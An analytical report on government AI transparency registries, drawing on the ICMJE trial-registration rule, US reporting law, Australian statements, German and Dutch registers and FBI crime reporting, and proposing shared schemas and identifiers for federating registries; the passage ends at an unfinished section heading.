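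In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, announced that its journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. From 1 July 2005, researchers had to register a new trial before enrolling the first patient. They had until 13 September to register trials already under way.

Deborah Zarin, Tony Tse and Nicholas Ide measured the rule's effect in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*. The registry grew by 73 per cent in those five months, from 13,153 trials to 22,714. Much of the growth came from older trials registered to meet the September deadline, but new registrations still ran at about 220 a week afterwards, compared with about 30 a week before the rule. The share of companies' entries with a vague name for the treatment also fell, from 10 per cent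 to 2 per cent.

The rule worked largely because it penalised researchers, who needed papers in these journals for their careers and could make sure that somebody registered the trial. Editors could enforce it by checking for a registration number, without having to prove bad faith or go to court. Researchers who skipped registration could not fix the problem later, because the rule required registration before the first patient joined.

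Even so, journals published many trials that had not been properly registered. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues (2009) checked 323 trials published in leading general and specialist journals in 2008. They found no registration for 28 per cent, and another 14 per cent had been registered only after the study ended. Fewer than half were adequately registered, meaning before the end of the trial and with a clear main outcome. Not every journal in the sample belonged to the editors' committee, but the figures show how much a registration requirement depends on editors enforcing it. Such a requirement also doesn't affect a company that never intended to publish.

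The United States uses the threat of fines to enforce a related duty. A 2007 law requires those responsible for certain clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of the trial's main completion date. The Food and Drug Administration can fine them more than $10,000 for each day they are late. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that, of the 4,209 trials with results due, results had been reported on time for 41 per cent and reported at all for 64 per cent. At that point the agency had not fined anybody. It sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in 2021, more than thirteen years after the law passed.

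The threat of a fine may have some effect even if nobody is fined. DeVito and colleagues found that companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, perhaps because drug companies employ compliance staff and depend on the same agency to approve their products. Some of the gap in compliance between the journals' rule and the law must also come from the difference in workload. Registering a trial, as the journals require, means describing a plan, while reporting results, as the law requires, means preparing tables of data on outcomes and side effects, which takes far longer.

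The EU will use fines to enforce registration in its AI database. A developer that fails to register a high-risk system will face a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. One argument for exempting them is that a fine would only move money from one public account to another. No one knows yet how often authorities will impose fines, and they can fine a developer only for a system they have discovered. China instead requires companies to file before they launch certain services.

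British ministers have so far avoided making filing a legal duty. After the AI white paper of March 2023, a member of the House of Lords asked about the case for such a duty, and the government replied that the standard was still evolving, according to Parallel Parliament. That answer was reasonable in 2023, when hardly anyone had used the form, but it is less convincing now that the standard is in its fourth version and departments have filed under it for more than two years.

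### Nil returns and questions from parliament

Under all of these methods, a body with no entries may have no AI, or it may never have looked. A nil return removes this ambiguity by requiring a named official to sign a statement that the body has nothing to register. If the body has left a system out, the official has signed a false statement. The British scope policy does not require nil returns, so an agency that searched thoroughly and found nothing looks the same as one that ignored the mandate.

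Parliaments already collect something like nil returns, in which an organisation reports that it has nothing to declare. On 18 November 2026, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked the Department for Work and Pensions whether it used any open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run) from a developer based in China. The department replied eight days later that it did not (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

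The reply is clear, a minister has put her name to it, and an error would embarrass the department. It also shows how a nil return can fail. A supplier may build its product on a Chinese model without advertising it, and the department did not say whether it had asked its suppliers. An official can sign in good faith after checking only the contracts that mention AI. The answer also applies to a single day and could be out of date as soon as a supplier switches models.

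Asking every organisation the same question produces something closer to a census. After budget hearings, the Australian senator Jane Hume sent departments and agencies a standard question about their AI subscriptions. Sixty-seven bodies had replied when iTnews published its count in *Fed gov pays to access at least six AI suites*. Together they held about 29,000 paid licences for Microsoft's Copilot. The Attorney-General's Department also reported 652 licences for a Google tool, and two other bodies reported small trials of Claude.

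Hume's question took her office very little work, though each of the 67 bodies had to do its own search. She learned what they pay for, but not what they use it for. A licence count would not show whether an official had asked Copilot to tidy up an email or to assess an asylum claim. Still, a standard question with a deadline reached dozens of bodies, including some that might never have reported to a voluntary registry.

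### Compiling entries centrally

A central team can also do the filing itself, working from contracts, licence records, privacy assessments and earlier answers to parliament. Canada built its federal register largely this way. This spares departments most of the form-filling and can reveal systems they forgot to mention, but the team can find only what somebody has already written down. It may also describe systems badly, because its members have never seen them in use.

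The cost of filing depends on how scattered an organisation's records are. The Scottish Government refused one freedom of information request about its AI systems because the details were spread across departments and collecting them would have exceeded the £600 limit. At the maximum hourly rate the Scottish rules allow, £600 buys 40 hours of staff time. A government can't reasonably spend that much on everyone who asks, but it is very little for a single search that would answer them all.

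UK ministers have become franker about which models the government uses. When an MP asked in April 2025 which generative AI or large language models were in use in the public sector, the minister Feryal Clark pointed to the records under the transparency standard (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). Those records could not have provided a full list, because the standard leaves out most internal uses.

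In reply to written question 44419, which an MP tabled on 18 November 2026, the government said more plainly that it does not track its use of AI models centrally. The Cabinet Office now plans to create a central view of that use. Until it exists, an MP who wants to know where government uses a particular model has to ask one department at a time, as Spencer did with the Department for Work and Pensions.

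The Cabinet Office would probably have more success getting departments to file if it first gathered the information it can collect without anyone's cooperation. Cloud companies' bills often show which models a customer has called, and licence records show which assistants staff can open. Departments would then need to correct a draft based on these records and explain what each tool does, which is easier than filling in a blank form. The registry would still miss models inside other companies' products unless contracts required suppliers to name them.

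### Which means raised completeness

The journal rule has the strongest evidence of having raised completeness, although Zarin and colleagues only counted registrations before and after it. Nobody knew how many trials were under way and unregistered in May 2005. But the number of trials that researchers start each week does not normally rise sevenfold in a summer, so most of the increase in registrations must have come from trials that would otherwise have gone unregistered.

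The same reasoning is much weaker for AI registries. Governments have been adopting AI very quickly, so a registry that caught the same fraction of systems every year would still have grown. The American totals may have doubled partly for this reason. The American evidence does show that more agencies now publish an inventory than when the Stanford researchers looked, but it gives little indication of how many systems each agency leaves out.

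The number of British records rose from about six to 157, too steep a rise for growing AI use to be the main explanation, especially as some of the new records describe well-established tools, such as the Met Office's weather-forecasting supercomputer. The mandate therefore probably raised completeness, but it was not the only cause. Over the same period the government mapped tools department by department, attached a condition to some spending, set a deadline and rewrote the form, and MPs criticised the slow start. The spending condition came into force only weeks before the March 2025 cut-off for the departments' list, so it can hardly explain why those tools have records. There is no count of nil returns from before or after the mandate.

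The phased rollout would allow a better test of whether practical help leads organisations to file records. Departments started mapping their tools in 2024, but the Government Digital Service began its campaign of tailored support sessions for other public bodies only in July 2025. If practical help works, filings from those bodies should have stayed low until that summer and then risen, while filings from departments should have risen earlier. Checking this would require a list of the bodies in each phase and the date of every record.

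## What happens when local bodies report for themselves

Staff who run a system usually know more about it than any central team, so many governments leave public bodies to describe their own AI. Australian agencies publish statements on their own websites. German authorities have several platforms with different purposes. Dutch ministries and municipalities write their own entries, but on one national website. In each country outsiders have looked for gaps, mostly without the help of nil returns, which are statements from bodies that they have no systems to report.

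### Australian agencies and their websites

Most Australian federal agencies had to publish an AI transparency statement by 28 February 2025. Each statement briefly explains why the agency uses AI, what kinds of work it uses AI for and how it monitors the results. Agencies don't have to list individual systems, so a regulator looking for the agencies that run a leaking model could read every statement without finding them. The policy requires statements from departments and agencies that are legally part of the federal government, encourages them from legally separate corporate entities, and exempts defence and intelligence. Fifty-five agencies met the deadline, according to Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test*.

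Six months later, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, looked for the statements as a member of the public might. They found no public collection of statements and no list of the agencies that had to publish one. The information commissioner's office gave them a list of 221 federal bodies, and they matched 198 of these to websites in the government directory.

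They first used a program to run Google searches across government web addresses, which returned 110 links. They then went through the bodies' websites one at a time, with a program and then by hand, and found 101 statements. They trust the second search more because it tied each statement to a particular body and left out organisations the policy doesn't cover. The official standard recommends linking to the statement from the site's main menu, but very few agencies had done so.

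After the researchers published their first results in October 2025, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which runs the policy, contacted them and in November gave them its own list of 92 bodies, all of which it considered to have complied. The commissioner's list lacked ten of the 92, including the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The DTA's list included a health agency that had closed in 2014 and omitted 23 bodies whose statements the researchers had already found. Some of those had published voluntarily, but Weatherall and colleagues could see no reason why the policy would not apply to most of them.

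The combined list had 208 bodies, and the researchers found no AI transparency statement for 100 of them. They set aside companies, courts, defence and intelligence bodies, and any body that another's statement might cover. That left 30 that the policy might bind, including the National Disability Insurance Agency, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority and the Reserve Bank. The DTA considers all 30 out of scope, according to *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), a summary by the ADM+S Centre, which published the study.

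The DTA has a good case for many of the 30. The three just named are corporate entities, which may publish but don't have to. Its case is weaker for the Net Zero Economy Authority (listed among the 30 as the Net Zero Economy Agency), because by March 2026 the DTA's own list of bound agencies included it. Even where the DTA is right about the law, the exemption covers some bodies whose decisions matter a great deal, such as the National Disability Insurance Agency, which decides what support hundreds of thousands of disabled people receive.

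Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) published a second count, made at about the same time, in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*. They found 101 statements among 173 bodies they considered eligible, which would put completeness at 58 per cent. The DTA's figure that month was 100 per cent. The gap comes mostly from how many bodies each count treated as eligible. Pan and colleagues probably included many corporate entities, so the DTA's figure may be closer to the true compliance rate, but nobody outside government could check it while the list was private.

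Many of the statements also contained little information. Weatherall and colleagues could not tell from five of the 110 whether the agency used AI at all. The online safety regulator, for instance, wrote that it "may employ AI" in various corporate functions. The Australian Federal Police described exploring ways to "enrich data", which could mean cleaning up a recording or predicting who will commit a crime. Fourteen agencies reported using no AI.

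Another 19 repeated or paraphrased the standard's wording that the public does not deal directly with AI, or feel significant effects from it, without human review. This wording combines three questions, so a reader of the Treasury's version cannot tell whether the public never deals with the AI, whether its effects are small, or whether an official checks each result. The Treasury did what the standard asked, so the problem is how the standard was drafted. Weatherall and colleagues recommend asking the three questions separately.

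They also recommended that the government gather the statements in one place, which the DTA did in March 2026. By then, all 94 agencies required to publish a statement had done so and 20 more had published voluntarily, according to the DTA (2026). The new page, DTA's *Australian Government AI transparency statements* (2026), links to the agencies' own websites, and the DTA does not validate what they publish. Statements are now easy to find, but comparing agencies still means opening more than a hundred pages of prose, because the statements share required topics without having common searchable fields.

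Ben Swift of the Australian National University began archiving the statements in November 2025, during the launch of the government's AI plan for the public service and several months before the government started its own index. His program visits every statement daily and saves any changes, a history the official page does not offer. By 12 June 2026, the program covered 112 statements and had logged 436 changes, according to ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker*.

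Australia may soon have better records of how its agencies use AI. The version of the policy published in December 2025 requires each agency to create an internal register of its AI uses that fall within the policy's scope and to name someone accountable for each use. Agencies don't have to publish these registers or describe them in their statements. Weatherall and colleagues want a later version of the policy to add a public list of uses or systems.

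### German platforms with different purposes

Germany's five platforms do not together form a registry, partly because they were built for different audiences. The Plattform Lernende Systeme promotes AI research and industry and lists 1,305 projects. KI.NRW maps AI applications in a single state, North Rhine-Westphalia. The KI-Observatorium publishes articles and statistics. Mission KI, which developed a quality standard for low-risk AI, stopped work in December 2025. The Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities", or MaKI) is the closest to a registry of government AI. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2025) calls the existing efforts at EU and federal level patchy and inconsistent, and wants a uniform register for the federal government and the states, backed by a legal duty.

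MaKI opened in January 2025 for federal bodies. Busse, Pruin and colleagues (2025), in *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten*, had planned it as a joint register for all three levels of government, but states and municipalities were still testing it in October 2025, according to the CDO-Forum's *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten (MaKI)* (2025). The platform listed 46 running systems at its launch. By May 2026, Peljto and colleagues counted 115 running systems and 205 others that were planned, being phased out or at a stage in between, so 36 per cent of the entries described a system in use. A footnote in the same paper gives this share as two-thirds, which is roughly the share not running, so the figures are probably reversed.

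Peljto and colleagues audited MaKI and the Plattform Lernende Systeme using only what any visitor to the sites could see. They turned Lorenz's proposal for a national register into checklists and marked each item as fulfilled, partly fulfilled, unfulfilled or "no access". MaKI fulfilled 25 of the 33 items on basic information about systems, and the Plattform Lernende Systeme fulfilled 23. These totals are rough, because a missing logo counts as much as a missing risk assessment.

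MaKI did much worse where providing the information would have taken officials some effort or embarrassed them. It has fields for data protection impact assessments, in which an organisation examines how a system's use of personal data could harm people. The auditors found these fields empty for every system they analysed, with no explanation. A reader cannot tell whether an assessment was unnecessary, was never carried out, or was carried out but not published. The auditors also found no entries from the Federal Criminal Police Office or the Federal Police, despite credible reports of AI use in German law enforcement.

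The "no access" marks cluster around quality control. Ten items concerned whether anyone reviews the data for consistency, completeness and timeliness, and the auditors could not assess eight of them for MaKI. Yet under the platform's entry rules, *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten* (2025), a member of the project's staff writes the entry, and a second person responsible for the same ministry or municipality checks it for plausibility, consistency, secrecy and blank compulsory fields before it appears. Outsiders can't see whether anybody follows this rule. The empty assessment fields suggest either that the second person doesn't object to blanks or that the fields are optional.

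Project staff also have a good deal of freedom to leave systems out. They may skip a system if it is not high-risk under the EU AI Act, has no bearing on fundamental rights as they use it, is in wide commercial use, and has not been substantially adapted for them. They may also skip systems used only for research. This spares a small authority from registering every office program with an AI feature, but it creates the same temptation as the EU's self-assessed exemption. If the leaking model runs inside a popular office assistant, MaKI could easily have no record of it.

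### The Dutch register

In the Netherlands, the interior ministry runs one website, the Algorithm Register, while ministries, municipalities and other public bodies write their own entries. Some cities had a registry before the national one existed. Amsterdam merged its own into the national register on 1 January 2025, which reduced its running costs, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026).

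On 5 June 2026 the register had 1,450 entries and 513 participating organisations, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). In July 2025 it had 1,034 entries and 471 organisations. Entries grew by 40 per cent in eleven months while the number of organisations grew by 9 per cent, so much of the growth probably came from bodies that had already joined. The ministry aims for 1,600 entries in 2026. At the pace of the first five months, about 27 a month, the register would reach that target before the end of the year.

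The figure of 513 organisations makes local coverage look better than it is, because a body can join without publishing anything. The dashboard gives the status of each body, and a count for five kinds of regional and local organisation shows how much the difference matters:

| Kind of body | Total | Published | Joined, nothing published | Not joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Municipalities | 342 | 195 | 89 | 58 |
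| Provinces | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Environmental services | 28 | 15 | 6 | 7 |
| Safety regions (fire and disaster response) | 25 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Public health regions | 25 | 2 | 1 | 22 |

Eighty-three per cent of municipalities have joined the register, but only 57 per cent have published anything on it. Across all five groups, about three in ten bodies that have joined have nothing on the register. The public health regions look worst, though a few of them, such as Amsterdam's, belong to a city government and may file under its name.

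Municipal coverage has improved. In a 2024 study that Peljto and colleagues discuss, Nieuwenhuizen found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. By June 2026, the share without a published entry had fallen to 43 per cent. The number of entries varies widely among municipalities that have published. Amsterdam has 69, Utrecht 45 and The Hague 43, while many others have one or two.

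Population doesn't explain all of the variation. Schiermonnikoog, an island with about a thousand residents, has published an entry. Zwolle, with more than 130,000, has joined the register but published nothing, and the same is true of Maastricht, Dordrecht and Zoetermeer. The register accepts fairly ordinary algorithms as well as high-risk AI, so it would be surprising if a city of that size had none to enter. But municipalities don't have to report that they have none, so the dashboard doesn't show whether these cities have algorithms they haven't entered.

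The ministries face more pressure, because parliament asked each of them for a letter on its plan to register algorithms with a significant impact on people. Prime Minister Schoof (2025) replied for the Ministry of General Affairs that it had completed an inventory in 2024, found one such algorithm and published it. His reply also amounts to a statement that the ministry had no others. The education ministry, Ministerie van OCW, had five entries across its organisations in May 2025 and expected all its units to finish their inventories by the end of that year. According to its letter, some independent public bodies in education reported using high-risk or impactful systems, but the minister has no authority over them and could only remind them to publish.

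MPs also asked whether the government should make registration a legal duty. The interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025) reported back that September. Its officials had advised in June that a law would slow registration, take a lot of time and money, and require expensive supervision. They favoured what they called mandatory self-regulation, backed by other measures to increase the number of entries.

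The officials are probably right that writing the law would take years, and public bodies might wait for its final wording before filing, as British departments had to wait for detailed rules. The argument about supervision is weaker, because the ministry already publishes a table of municipalities with no entries. Someone could write to the 147 municipalities listed and ask each for an entry or a statement that it has nothing to register, without creating a new inspectorate.

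### What happened when the FBI changed its form

American crime statistics offer a longer record of local reporting. The FBI has compiled them since 1930 from police agencies, which now number more than 18,000. Agencies usually send their figures to a state office, which passes them to the FBI. Federal law doesn't require local police to take part, though some states do.

For most of that time, agencies sent in monthly totals, generally counting only the most serious offence in each incident. The FBI also developed a much more detailed format, the National Incident-Based Reporting System, which uses a separate record for each incident to describe every offence, the victims and any property involved. The FBI gave agencies several years' notice that it would accept only the detailed format from January 2021. Many agencies had to replace or reprogram their records software and retrain staff.

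About 85 per cent of US law enforcement agencies reported crime data to the FBI for 2020. For 2021 the share fell to about 63 per cent, and those agencies covered about 65 per cent of the population. The missing agencies included the New York and Los Angeles police departments and nearly all agencies in California and Florida. The FBI had to estimate the missing data, and the margin of error for murders was too wide to tell whether they had risen or fallen since 2020.

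Coverage recovered quickly, largely because the FBI again accepted totals in the old format for 2022 from agencies that had not switched. About 83 per cent of agencies reported for that year, covering roughly 94 per cent of the population, and population coverage reached about 96 per cent for 2024. Some of the improvement came from agencies that had completed the switch.

Adding fields to an AI registry is much less work for local staff than adopting a new police records system, so any fall in reporting should be smaller. But if a central team requires the underlying model, the impact assessment and the supplier for every system, small authorities that could have provided a name and a purpose may stop reporting. The FBI's retreat suggests a compromise, in which a body that can't complete the long form files a short one, and the registry labels it as a short form.

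The FBI also had a list of the agencies that could report, which the Australian researchers lacked. It could therefore measure the fall in reporting, name the missing departments and see them return. Estimation helped too, since a statistician can make a reasonable guess at burglaries in a town that hasn't reported from similar towns nearby, but can't use Utrecht's entries in an AI register to guess which language model Zwolle uses.

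### Why local bodies leave gaps

Lack of staff is the usual explanation, and it must account for some of the missing entries. A small body may have no one who understands both the software and the form. Pan and colleagues found that many small Australian agencies also depend on a larger department for their computer systems. The Department of the Senate, for example, relies on the Department of Parliamentary Services. The small agency may not know what AI its systems contain, and the department that runs them may not know how the agency uses them, so a reader has to combine the statements from both.

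Staffing alone probably doesn't explain which Dutch municipalities have filed, since some tiny ones have and some cities have not. A more likely cause in the cities that haven't filed is that they haven't assigned registration to a particular person. The interior ministry has asked the government's audit service to study how organisations experience the publication process and how consistently they fill in entries, which should make the causes clearer.

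Suppliers and secrecy rules keep other systems out of the register or limit the detail in their entries. Staff who file on MaKI must respect trade secrets, copyright and confidentiality, and must decide what these cover, consulting a specialist if in doubt. They may not enter classified information, even at the lowest grade, "for official use only". A cautious official will tend to leave a field blank, because publishing a supplier's secret could lead to a lawsuit, while omitting it has no consequence. It is unknown how many entries are missing for this reason.

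Differing definitions of AI create a third kind of gap. The Australian Taxation Office does not regard rules-based analytics as AI, so its statement leaves them out. Pan and colleagues point out that an agency can use machine learning to derive rules from old data and then run them as fixed rules, which might escape reporting even though they carry over any errors in the data. Only 41 per cent of the Australian statements define AI, so readers often can't tell what an agency chose to exclude. The Dutch avoid much of this problem by registering algorithms in general. The dashboard lists 41 high-risk AI systems, 653 "impactful algorithms" and 757 others.

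The last explanation is that nothing happens to a body that doesn't file. Neither the Australian policy nor its standard provides for any penalty, and Weatherall and colleagues doubt that a court would enforce them, because judges are reluctant to treat a breach of policy as a breach of law. Yet even without a penalty, the number of Australian agencies with statements rose from 55 at the deadline to more than 90 by November. The DTA had a list of the bodies it considered bound, agencies had to send it a link when they published, and the statements were short, with a median length of about 500 words. This seems to have been enough to get agencies to publish, but the statements were not very informative, and the DTA doesn't check whether they are.

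Uncertainty about who must report is the easiest of these causes to remove. A government can publish a list of the bodies it expects to report and show the status of each, as the Dutch dashboard does for municipalities. It would then need a third status, beside "published" and "not published", for bodies that report having no systems to register.

### What local staff do better

Local staff can describe a use that a central team might never notice. IP Australia, the Australian patent and trade mark office, said in its statement that it has a fully automated tool that checks trade marks and deals directly with the public. Weatherall and colleagues found specific examples like this the most useful part of the statements.

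MaKI's rules make use of this local knowledge. The federal government's IT centre, ITZBund, runs an AI portal called KIPITZ for other authorities. ITZBund enters the portal in MaKI as its developer, and every authority that adopts it enters it again as a deployer. A regulator who learned of a fault in KIPITZ could use these entries to find which authorities to call, although any that had not filed would be missing.

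The regulator would also want a contact at each authority. MaKI's profiles include a way to contact the people behind a system, and the staff who write the entries are responsible for their content and for keeping them current, according to the digital ministry's presentation *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten* (BMDS, 2026). In Australia the contact is an official accountable for the agency's AI as a whole. The Australian Research Council gives its official's name, phone number and email address. But 11 of the 110 statements did not mention an accountable official, and eight of those came from agencies that use AI. Seven more mentioned an official without identifying them or giving contact details.

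Writing the entry can also change how an organisation handles its systems. Nieuwenhuizen found that registration made Dutch civil servants consider whether an algorithm was justified, what legal basis it had and how they managed its risks. She called the register a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". This benefit would largely disappear if a central team wrote the entries for them, but it doesn't depend on where the entries are stored, and Amsterdam still writes its own after giving up its separate register website.

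## Joining separate registries

A federated registry works for a regulator only if one search covers every registry in it. Eastmere, an invented council, keeps its own registry and is one of the 40 councils running the benefits chatbot. An official there fills in an entry for the chatbot, which residents know as Ask Eastmere. A national index then has to copy the entry, link it to the other 39 councils' entries for the same product, and return it when the regulator searches for the leaking model. The entry can go missing at any of these steps.

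### A shared core of fields

An index can search reliably only on fields that the local registries share. To estimate how many fields that is, Das and Guha checked the schemas of the 14 national registries and two international collections whose records they had compiled, looking for 23 common fields. All 16 schemas have fields for a system's name and the organisation responsible for it. Fifteen have a field for the type of technology, and 14 have fields for a description and the stage the system has reached.

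Other fields are much rarer. Only the American inventory has a field for appeals. Only the Netherlands and the United States have one for risks, only France and the Netherlands have one for legal basis, and only France and the United States have one for outside evaluation. A welfare adviser could learn from an index of the shared fields that a benefits tool exists, but not what law permits it or how a claimant can challenge it.

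Das and Guha also compared the schemas in pairs, using a measure called Jaccard similarity:

similarity = fields in both schemas ÷ fields in at least one of them

Identical schemas score 1, and schemas with nothing in common score 0. Two schemas with 12 fields each, eight of them shared, have 16 different fields between them and score 0.5. The average across all 120 pairs was 0.53, and scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.85. Chile and Colombia were the most alike, but the next most similar pair was Mexico's registry and a collection of European cases, so geography doesn't explain much.

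Two registries can be joined even if their score is low. If all five of Argentina's fields appear among the 21 in the American schema, the pair scores only 0.24, yet every Argentine record would fit into an index built on those five fields. A high score can also be misleading, because fields on the same subject count as a match even if their definitions differ. Das and Guha treated "human review required", "human intervention" and "human involved in the final decision" as one field. An official who corrects the chatbot's spelling has intervened but hasn't taken the final decision, so two registries could record different answers for the same system.

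Federation would become easier if new registries copied one another, but Das and Guha found no sign of this. Pairs of registries that started within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.540, against 0.504 for pairs that started further apart. The gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.184) in a test that repeatedly shuffled the starting years among the registries. With only 16 schemas, the test could easily miss a modest effect, and it doesn't show how any schema has changed since its launch. Still, governments that want a common schema should probably not wait for one to emerge.

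Das and Guha suggest a small core of fields, such as a system identifier, the responsible organisation, the stage the system has reached and the date of the last update. Registries could then add modules on subjects such as procurement, risk and how to contest a decision. The regulator with the leaking model would also need the core to include the underlying model and a contact.

### Many fields or filled fields

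A longer schema gives organisations more chances to leave blanks. Das and Guha examined 187 registry-field pairs across the 16 schemas. Organisations had filled in the field in every record for 61.5 per cent of the pairs, and in fewer than half the records for 12.8 per cent.

The registries of Colombia, Mexico and Singapore, like Argentina's, had no blanks, though Singapore's schema is also short, with eight of the fields. The much longer American inventory is the only one with a field for appeals, and agencies often leave it blank. Some of these blanks may be harmless, because a question about appeals makes little sense for a tool that sorts engineering drawings.

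The Dutch register's form is fairly long, but its entries are on average 84 per cent complete, as calculated from Das and Guha's figures. According to MinBZK's *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024), the interior ministry's guide to the form, no field is legally required. But an entry appears on the website only if it has a name, short description, organisation, status, contact and category. If officials leave certain other fields blank, the website prints "field not filled in", so readers can see what is missing.

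An average completion rate also doesn't show whether the blanks are in the fields that matter most for a search. If a regulator filters the 3,611 American entries by a field that is 54.9 per cent complete, the inventory's average, the search skips about 1,630 entries, any of which might run the leaking model. A blank in a procurement field, by contrast, inconveniences only people who want to know about procurement. A federation should therefore require complete answers in a short core and accept some gaps in the longer modules.

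### Three European schemas

The Eurocities network based its shared standard on Amsterdam and Helsinki's early registers and published it in January 2023, as Wray (2023), in *Standard launched to help cities open up about algorithms*, reported. Eurocities' *Algorithm transparency standard* (2023) describes it as a minimum set of fields for registries that can work together. Cities can download it as a spreadsheet or in a format that software can check. The Dutch national standard has 32 fields, and Lorenz's proposal for Germany has 30. The three schemas differ most on the subjects that overseers are likely to ask about:

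| Subject | Dutch standard | Eurocities standard | Lorenz's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Shares a text field with the data the system uses in operation | Has its own required field | Shares a short description with operating data |
| Risks | One text field, plus three on impact assessments | Fields for risks and risk category | Nine fields on risks and impact assessments |
| Objections | No separate field | Field for the objection procedure | No separate field |
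| Underlying model | No separate field | Field for methods and models | No separate field |

The risk fields in Lorenz's schema mostly come in pairs, with one field recording whether an authority carried out an assessment and the next giving the result. The schema has much less on data. *Ein verbindliches KI-Transparenzregister für Deutschland* (Vieth-Ditlmann, Lorenz and Botta, 2025) explains that this is because data vary so much and change so often that describing them in detail would take officials a lot of work for little public benefit.

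The Eurocities standard has the best fields for the regulator and for a claimant who wants to object. But Peljto and colleagues point out that every answer is free text and nobody enforces its required fields. They also found that none of the three schemas has a place to attach a model card, which is a developer's standard summary of what a model does and how well it performs. A link to the model card would let a specialist look up technical details without making the entry longer for everyone else.

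To build an index across these schemas, a program can merge a city's separate answers on training data and operating data into one Dutch-style paragraph, but it can't reliably split a Dutch paragraph into two, because the official may not have said which data trained the system. If overseers want to search by training data or by model, every local registry needs to keep those fields separate from the start.

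### Local fields and common terms

Eastmere may want to record things that the national index doesn't need, such as when the chatbot's contract ends and which manager can switch it off. The Dutch standard lets local registries add fields or organise their entries differently, and suggests that internal ones will probably need to record who is responsible for each algorithm. Local staff then have a reason to maintain the registry for their own use, and the index ignores the extra fields.

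Extra fields cause problems when they hold information the index needs. If the core has no field for the underlying model, Eastmere might add one while a neighbouring council names the model in its description. The index would drop Eastmere's extra field but keep the neighbour's description, so the regulator's search would find only one of two councils running the same software. Local registries should be free to add fields but not to rename, redefine or remove the core ones.

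Shared fields also need shared terms. Eastmere might list the chatbot's status as "live" where the index has "in use". Das and Guha converted such terms into seven categories: planned, in development, pilot, operational, completed, retired and unknown. When they couldn't tell what a term meant, they left it out of their comparisons. This was sensible for research, but if a regulator's search omits unclear entries without warning, the regulator may conclude that a system is not running when it is.

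Technology labels are harder to standardise. *Regelungen zur Nutzung* (2025), the entry rules for the German platform Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten (MaKI), lists ten technologies and methods that an AI system may use. They include natural language processing, deep learning, generative AI and machine learning, and a chatbot could use all four. Peljto and colleagues criticise MaKI's field for AI methods because it mixes techniques with areas of application. If one authority labels its chatbot "generative AI" and another chooses "natural language processing", a search for either label will miss one of the chatbots.

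A central team can prevent much of this by publishing a list of permitted answers with a definition of each. The Dutch standard bases organisations' names and policy areas on official lists, but suppliers' names are free text. A list of AI models would need regular additions as developers release new versions, and an "unknown" option, because some officials know only which cloud company they pay.

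### Identifiers that survive a change of name

Even a carefully typed name can stop linking records, because Eastmere might rename the chatbot or merge with a neighbouring council. Each entry therefore needs an identifier that stays the same when its details change. The organisation and the product need identifiers too, so that the regulator can find every system Eastmere runs and every organisation that runs the chatbot.

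The Dutch register has only part of this. If several bodies use the same algorithm, each must make its own entry, so 40 municipalities using the same chatbot would produce 40 entries. None of the 32 fields holds a common product number to connect them. An earlier version had a field for a national identifier, but the ministry dropped it in version 1.0.0. A body can supply an entry's number in its own registry, but this is optional and the public never sees it. A public field can hold a link to the local entry, but these links tend to break when a council redesigns its site.

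A draft reporting standard from MinBZK is better for identifying organisations because it has a field for the official number of the organisation that owns the system. Another field links to the government's list of public services. Both fields are optional, and a name can be used instead if the number is missing.

Lorenz's schema includes a link to the system's entry in the EU database. If all 40 councils gave the same link, an index could group their entries without comparing names. This would work only for systems in the EU database, which doesn't cover ordinary chatbots. For those, a national index could let the supplier register the chatbot once and give the councils its number to copy.

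### Harvesting the entries

Harvesting is the automatic copying of entries from local registries into the index. A program visits Eastmere's registry every night, requests whatever has changed since its last visit, checks that the core fields are there and stores a copy. This requires entries in a form that software can read.

Many registries don't let other software retrieve their entries directly. Das and Guha did not use three registries as separate sources: Australia's because it requires special membership, and China's and India's because Das and Guha could only look up entries and found no official download. They converted web feeds and pages into tables for Argentina, Brazil, Norway and others. This is manageable for a single study, but a program that reads web pages every night can fail whenever someone changes their layout. MaKI lets users export entries, but Peljto and colleagues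 found that it gives other software no direct access.

Deletions can go unnoticed. If Eastmere removes the chatbot's entry, a program that collects only new and changed entries will leave the old version in the index. Libraries and archives have long shared catalogue records through the OAI-PMH protocol, which lets a repository mark a record as deleted so that collecting programs can remove it too. An AI registry could keep the entry and mark it as retired, because an overseer may later want to know what the council was running.

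The program may also stop reaching Eastmere's registry, perhaps because the council has moved its website. The index would go on showing its last copies, which would look just like fresh ones. Every search result should therefore show the date of the last successful harvest, and someone in the central team should get a warning when the program can't reach a registry.

Changes to the schema also complicate the copying. The Dutch standard lists four versions, and each entry must record which one the official used. The third version had a separate field for whether an algorithm learns by itself. The current version asks for this in the technical description, so a reader looking for self-learning algorithms must read the text of newer entries. According to the Algorithm Register's *Release notes*, search results now show each entry's version because the available information may differ.

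### Matching duplicates and keeping the source

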